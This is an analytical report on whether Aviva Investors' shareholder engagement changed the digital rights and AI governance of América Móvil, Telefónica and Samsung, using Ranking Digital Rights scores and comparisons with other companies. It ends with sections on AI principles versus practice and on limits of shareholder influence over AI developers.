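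Schroders was nevertheless much less supportive of AI resolutions than Aviva Investors. It backed six of the 14 on which Stewart and Meng found its vote. Aviva Investors supported the requests for AI reports at Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, but Schroders opposed them because it feared the companies might have to disclose commercially sensitive information.

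## Did the companies change, and was investor pressure the reason?

América Móvil has made several of the changes that Aviva Investors requested in 2021. Samsung has made fewer, and Telefónica was already doing most of what the investors wanted. It is much harder to show that Aviva Investors caused any of these changes. The clearest early improvement at América Móvil was its first transparency report, which it published before the investors announced their joint letter in October 2021. The company has credited RDR's ranking for the report.

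The table shows RDR's overall scores. The 2020 edition covers policies up to 15 September 2020, so it serves as a baseline for the 2021 talks.

| Company | 2020 edition | 2022 edition | Newest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| América Móvil | 22% (8th of 12) | 32% (7th) | 41% (3rd, 2026) |
| Telefónica | 49% (1st of 12) | 57% (1st) | 57% (1st, 2026) |
| Samsung | 23% (12th of 14) | 26% (joint 11th) | 28% (12th, 2025) |

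These scores are only roughly comparable. RDR's 2020 findings on Samsung included its cloud storage service, which later editions left out. RDR also rescored parts of Telefónica's 2026 assessment, which offset a real decline in what the company disclosed. A change of two or three points could therefore come from changes in the method. América Móvil's 19-point rise is probably too large to be explained that way, and RDR identified specific new policies behind it.

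### América Móvil

Before the talks, América Móvil published very little about digital rights. In its 2020 report card on the company, *América Móvil, S.A.B. de C.V.*, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found no evidence that the company assessed risks to privacy, free expression or equal treatment. The company had no public policy on government orders to block content or shut down networks, and it published no figures on government requests for user data. RDR recommended that the company disclose its due diligence and explain how it handles government demands. Aviva Investors later asked for much the same.

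By June 2022 América Móvil had a new group-wide privacy policy, said it assessed the privacy impact of its work, and had become the first Latin American telecoms company to publish a stand-alone transparency report. In its *Communications Transparency Report 2020*, the company described how it checks the legal basis of each government order. It also reported 128,541 requests for customer information in North America and the Caribbean during 2020, of which it fulfilled 105,113, or about 82%. That region includes Mexico, the United States, Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic, so readers couldn't tell how many requests came from the Mexican authorities. RDR criticised the company for combining countries and leaving out its European subsidiaries.

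RDR found in the 2026 edition that América Móvil had since started reporting requests for user information by country. The company has also published a global policy on government demands to block content or restrict accounts that commits it to pushing back against inappropriate ones, but it still doesn't publish the number of those demands. It gives customers more information about the data it collects and infers about them, and they can object to the use of that data for targeted advertising. América Móvil has therefore moved in the requested direction on due diligence, government demands and user data, but gaps remain in each.

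América Móvil's AI governance changed more slowly. In 2020 the company had no formal commitment to human rights in its use of algorithms. In 2022 RDR credited it with an ethical statement on algorithms, covering values such as non-discrimination, but found no assessment of the algorithms' impact on human rights. By 31 August 2025, the cut-off for the 2026 edition, the company had committed to respect human rights in developing and using AI, and had extended its impact assessments to AI. The assessments also follow a more regular cycle, and the executives who must consider the findings have clearer duties.

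However, RDR's 2026 report card is not entirely consistent about América Móvil's assessment of AI. In the detailed findings, RDR credits the company with an assessment process that clearly covers AI, but in the key takeaways it says the company had yet to "carry out systematic risk assessment on its AI or algorithmic systems". Both could be true if the company has a procedure but hasn't shown that it regularly applies it. RDR also urged it to adopt concrete safeguards for designing, deploying and overseeing AI, so the progress so far is mainly in commitments and procedures.

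Better policies also didn't prevent serious failures. The company's privacy score rose from 22% in the 2020 edition to 43% in the 2026 edition. But when Telcel, its Mexican mobile operator, began linking phone numbers to government identification in early 2026, as a new law required, a flaw in Telcel's system temporarily exposed subscribers' names, national ID numbers, tax numbers and email addresses. In Peru, a court stopped another subsidiary from inserting audio advertisements into phone calls.

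### Telefónica

Telefónica's high scores are weak evidence of investor influence because it already led the ranking. According to Ranking Digital Rights' 2020 report card, *Telefónica, S.A.*, the company was already assessing how government regulations, its own rules and its algorithms affected human rights. It had also published AI principles and working policies for applying them. The gaps in its assessments were targeted advertising and zero rating, which lets customers use certain apps without using up their data allowance.

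Telefónica filled both gaps by June 2022, and RDR found that it was then the only company in either of its rankings to assess every topic in RDR's standards. RDR had recommended the expansion in its 2020 edition. On 18 May 2021 the campaign group Access Now (2021) wrote to Telefónica's chief executive, and its only request was that the company follow that recommendation. Seven weeks later Ormazabal (2021), the company's director of environment and human rights, replied that Telefónica was already working on it. The October investor letter therefore came too late to start the work, although it might have helped to finish it.

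Some of the progress has since been reversed. Telefónica switched from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to Deloitte for its human rights assessments. It also removed its commitment to consider the effects of enforcing its own policies. In 2022 it had left the Global Network Initiative, a body in which companies, campaigners, academics and investors work on government demands that threaten users' rights. Telefónica's governance score in RDR's ranking fell for the first time, from 85% to 80%.

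The decline coincided with the Saudi government's purchase of a significant stake in Telefónica in 2023 and the company's sale of most of its Spanish-speaking Latin American businesses, but RDR did not show that either caused it. A count of engagement outcomes could include the wider assessments of 2022 but omit the later decline.

Telefónica remains the strongest of the 12 telecoms companies on AI governance, but its AI principles date from 2018, three years before the talks.

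### Samsung

Samsung still hasn't met one of Aviva Investors' most specific requests, which was to disclose government demands and censorship. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found in its 2020 report card, *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd.*, that the company published nothing about how it handled such demands, although South Korean law allowed it to. In the 2025 edition, RDR found that Samsung still published nothing about this and called its transparency on the subject the weakest of all the companies assessed. Kakao, another South Korean technology company, has disclosed requests to restrict content since 2012.

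The 2022 edition is a poor test of whether the talks with Samsung had an effect, because it covers policies in force on 1 November 2021, less than a month after the investors announced their letter. The 2025 edition is a better test because its cut-off was 1 August 2024.

Samsung's privacy score rose from 29% to 37% between the 2022 and 2025 editions, the largest improvement among the 14 platforms. It explained more clearly what user data it collects, how it combines data from different services and how soon it deletes data after a customer closes an account. This matches what Aviva Investors requested. But between 2021 and 2024 Samsung was also fighting two lawsuits in Illinois over its use of biometric data, which gave it another reason to review its privacy policy. Its score for freedom of expression fell from 17% to 12% between the same two editions, largely because it began requiring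 a phone number from all account holders in South Korea.

In 2025, Samsung's only evidence of human rights due diligence was a system for reviewing privacy risks. It already had AI principles in 2020, and by 2025 it was the only platform to base them clearly on international human rights standards. But RDR found no evidence of due diligence on its algorithms, and no working policies for how staff should develop or use them.

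### Competing explanations

The companies have given some evidence about why they changed. In August 2023, RDR interviewed representatives of América Móvil, Telefónica and the South African operator MTN for *Three Telecom Giants Take on Improved Human Rights Policies*. América Móvil named RDR as a major inspiration for its transparency report, and said that seeing competitors' scores jump had helped the push for changes inside the company. Telefónica used RDR's standards as a model for an online centre that explains its policies on privacy, security and free expression. RDR also influenced MTN's decision to conduct new human rights assessments.

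These interviews are useful because they describe how decisions came about inside the companies. But RDR was asking about its own influence, and the companies had reason to stay on good terms with the organisation that scores them. In its account of the interviews, RDR doesn't credit Aviva Investors or the joint investor programme with any particular change.

Investors may still have made RDR's standards more persuasive. Carlo Drauth, Telefónica's head of responsible business and human rights, said an accepted benchmark helps him show colleagues that digital rights matter to "the broader stakeholder community". A manager in his position could plausibly make a stronger case to executives for a new policy if shareholders used the same benchmark. But the letters and interviews do not show how much difference the investors made.

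The dates also limit how much of the change can be attributed to the joint letter. On 9 July 2021, América Móvil's compliance officer wrote that the company had already published its paper on government requests that year (Tapia Mejía, 2021). He described it as part of a wider programme that included new compliance policies and common privacy standards across 25 operations. Investors had been contacting the sector since 2018, so an earlier conversation could have contributed, but the company evidently had its own plans.

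All three companies were also improving before 2021. *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* compares RDR's 2019 and 2020 editions using only the questions that were the same in both. On those questions, América Móvil gained 3.15 points, Samsung 3.5 and Telefónica 4.3. Of the 24 companies RDR assessed in both years, 22 made some progress.

Regulation may explain some of the later changes. In its *Executive Summary* (2026), Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) suggested that the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive had influenced telecoms companies well beyond Europe. The directive emphasises board oversight, risk management and data governance, the areas where RDR found the largest improvements. The investors also doubted that voluntary action would be enough. Their *Investor Statement in Support of Internet Regulations to Respect the Digital Rights* (January 2022) refers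 to the "significant gaps" that voluntary measures leave.

### Companies with other lead investors

By RDR's scores, the companies where Aviva Investors led did not improve more than similar companies where it did not lead. We would expect them to have improved more if its leadership made a large difference.

MTN is the closest match for América Móvil. Its score rose from 23% in 2020 to 34% in 2022 and 42% in 2026, compared with 22%, 32% and 41% for América Móvil. MTN was in the joint investor programme too, but Aviva Investors did not lead the talks with MTN. *Some progress but more stagnation in 2022* (Rogoff, 2022) reported that both companies published their first transparency reports in the same period.

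Samsung gained five points between 2020 and 2025. Of the four other platforms that scored 25% or less in Ranking Digital Rights' 2020 results, *Will we govern tech?*, Amazon gained seven points and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent gained eight each, according to the 2025 scores in Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. Other investors led the talks with those four. The differences are small, and RDR changed some of the services it evaluated, so the comparison doesn't show that Aviva Investors was a worse lead. But it doesn't support the claim that its leadership produced unusual progress either.

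Companies outside the programme also improved, which again casts doubt on investor pressure as the reason. In *Global Funds Representing Nearly US$6T Call for Due Diligence in ICT Sector* (2021), the Investor Alliance for Human Rights credited investor engagement with persuading many technology and telecoms companies to adopt human rights policies. But by 2022 Ooredoo of Qatar had also published a commitment to privacy and free expression, though the Alliance's list does not include it among the companies investors engaged. Ooredoo's overall score then rose from 9% to 14%, the same five-point rise as the telecoms average. The governance score of e& (formerly Etisalat), also outside the programme, rose by more than 20 points.

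Neither company is a perfect control, because both received the October 2021 letter and both started near the bottom, where a few basic policies can raise a score quickly. Vodafone and AT&T, which were in the programme, each lost two points between 2022 and 2026. Companies could therefore improve without taking part in investor talks, and taking part did not guarantee improvement.

Studies of larger samples offer more support for joint engagement in general. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 engagements by one large asset manager with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, and working with other investors raised the success rate on environmental and social issues. Their later paper, *Coordinated Engagements*, found that joint efforts worked better when supporting investors backed a lead investor, the structure the digital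 rights programme used.

These findings make it plausible that Aviva Investors' work helped. But the investors in these studies chose which companies to approach, and may have picked those more likely to change. In the 2015 study, the asset manager also judged success against its own objectives, so its results have the same weakness as Aviva Investors' reported outcomes.

### AI principles and AI practice

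The ethical AI coalition that Aviva Investors joined began after the World Benchmarking Alliance found that only 20 of 150 large technology companies, or 13%, disclosed principles for ethical AI. The Alliance described the coalition's request for such principles as "a first step". The Alliance now assesses 200 companies, so the number with principles could rise simply because it added companies that already had them.

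In its 2026 edition, RDR found that 11 of the 12 telecoms companies had published AI principles or a human rights commitment on AI, a first step that Axiata, e&, MTN and Ooredoo had all taken since 2022. The coalition may have helped, but in the same period generative AI became a mass-market product and the EU adopted its AI Act, so companies had commercial and legal reasons to publish something about AI whether or not an investor asked.

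Fewer companies met the requests that involve more work. Six of the 12 said, mostly in brief and general terms, that they assessed the human rights impact of their AI or algorithms. Only Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica had introduced concrete policies for developing AI. Deutsche Telekom's policy covers safeguards before design, during development and after launch. None of the 12 said whether customers could refuse to let their data be used to develop algorithms.

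A company can have a detailed policy without changing how it builds or releases AI. Suppose an operator uses an AI system to decide which customers may buy a phone on credit. It could publish principles against discrimination, assess the system and find that it wrongly rejects people from poorer districts. The assessment would change the company's AI only if the operator then retrained the system, changed the approval threshold or stopped using it. RDR could give the operator credit for the assessment without knowing whether it did any of these things.

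To show that it influenced AI itself, an investor would need evidence that its request led to a decision such as delaying a launch or removing a feature. RDR's findings on América Móvil, Samsung and Telefónica contain no such case.

### Limits on shareholder influence

At some of the most important AI companies, even a large group of investors cannot force a change. Meta and Alphabet each have a class of shares, held mainly by their founders, that carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. These shares give Mark Zuckerberg control of Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet.

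The effect is visible in the 2024 vote on AI misinformation at Meta, where support was 17% overall but 54% excluding insiders' votes. This implies that outside shareholders cast only about 31% of the votes. Even if all of them had supported the resolution, it would have lost by more than two to one. The same calculation for the equivalent vote at Alphabet gives an outside share of about 39%. Such votes can embarrass a board and show it what other shareholders think, but the founders can ignore them.

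Asset managers have had even less access to AI developers that aren't publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers as private companies, and neither had listed its shares by the end of 2025. Aviva Investors therefore couldn't vote at either company's AGM or threaten a shareholder resolution during the years of its digital rights talks and first AI votes.

A stock market listing would not necessarily give outside investors control. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Investors can press listed companies that fund these developers or sell their models, such as Microsoft and Amazon, but those companies would then have to persuade the developers.
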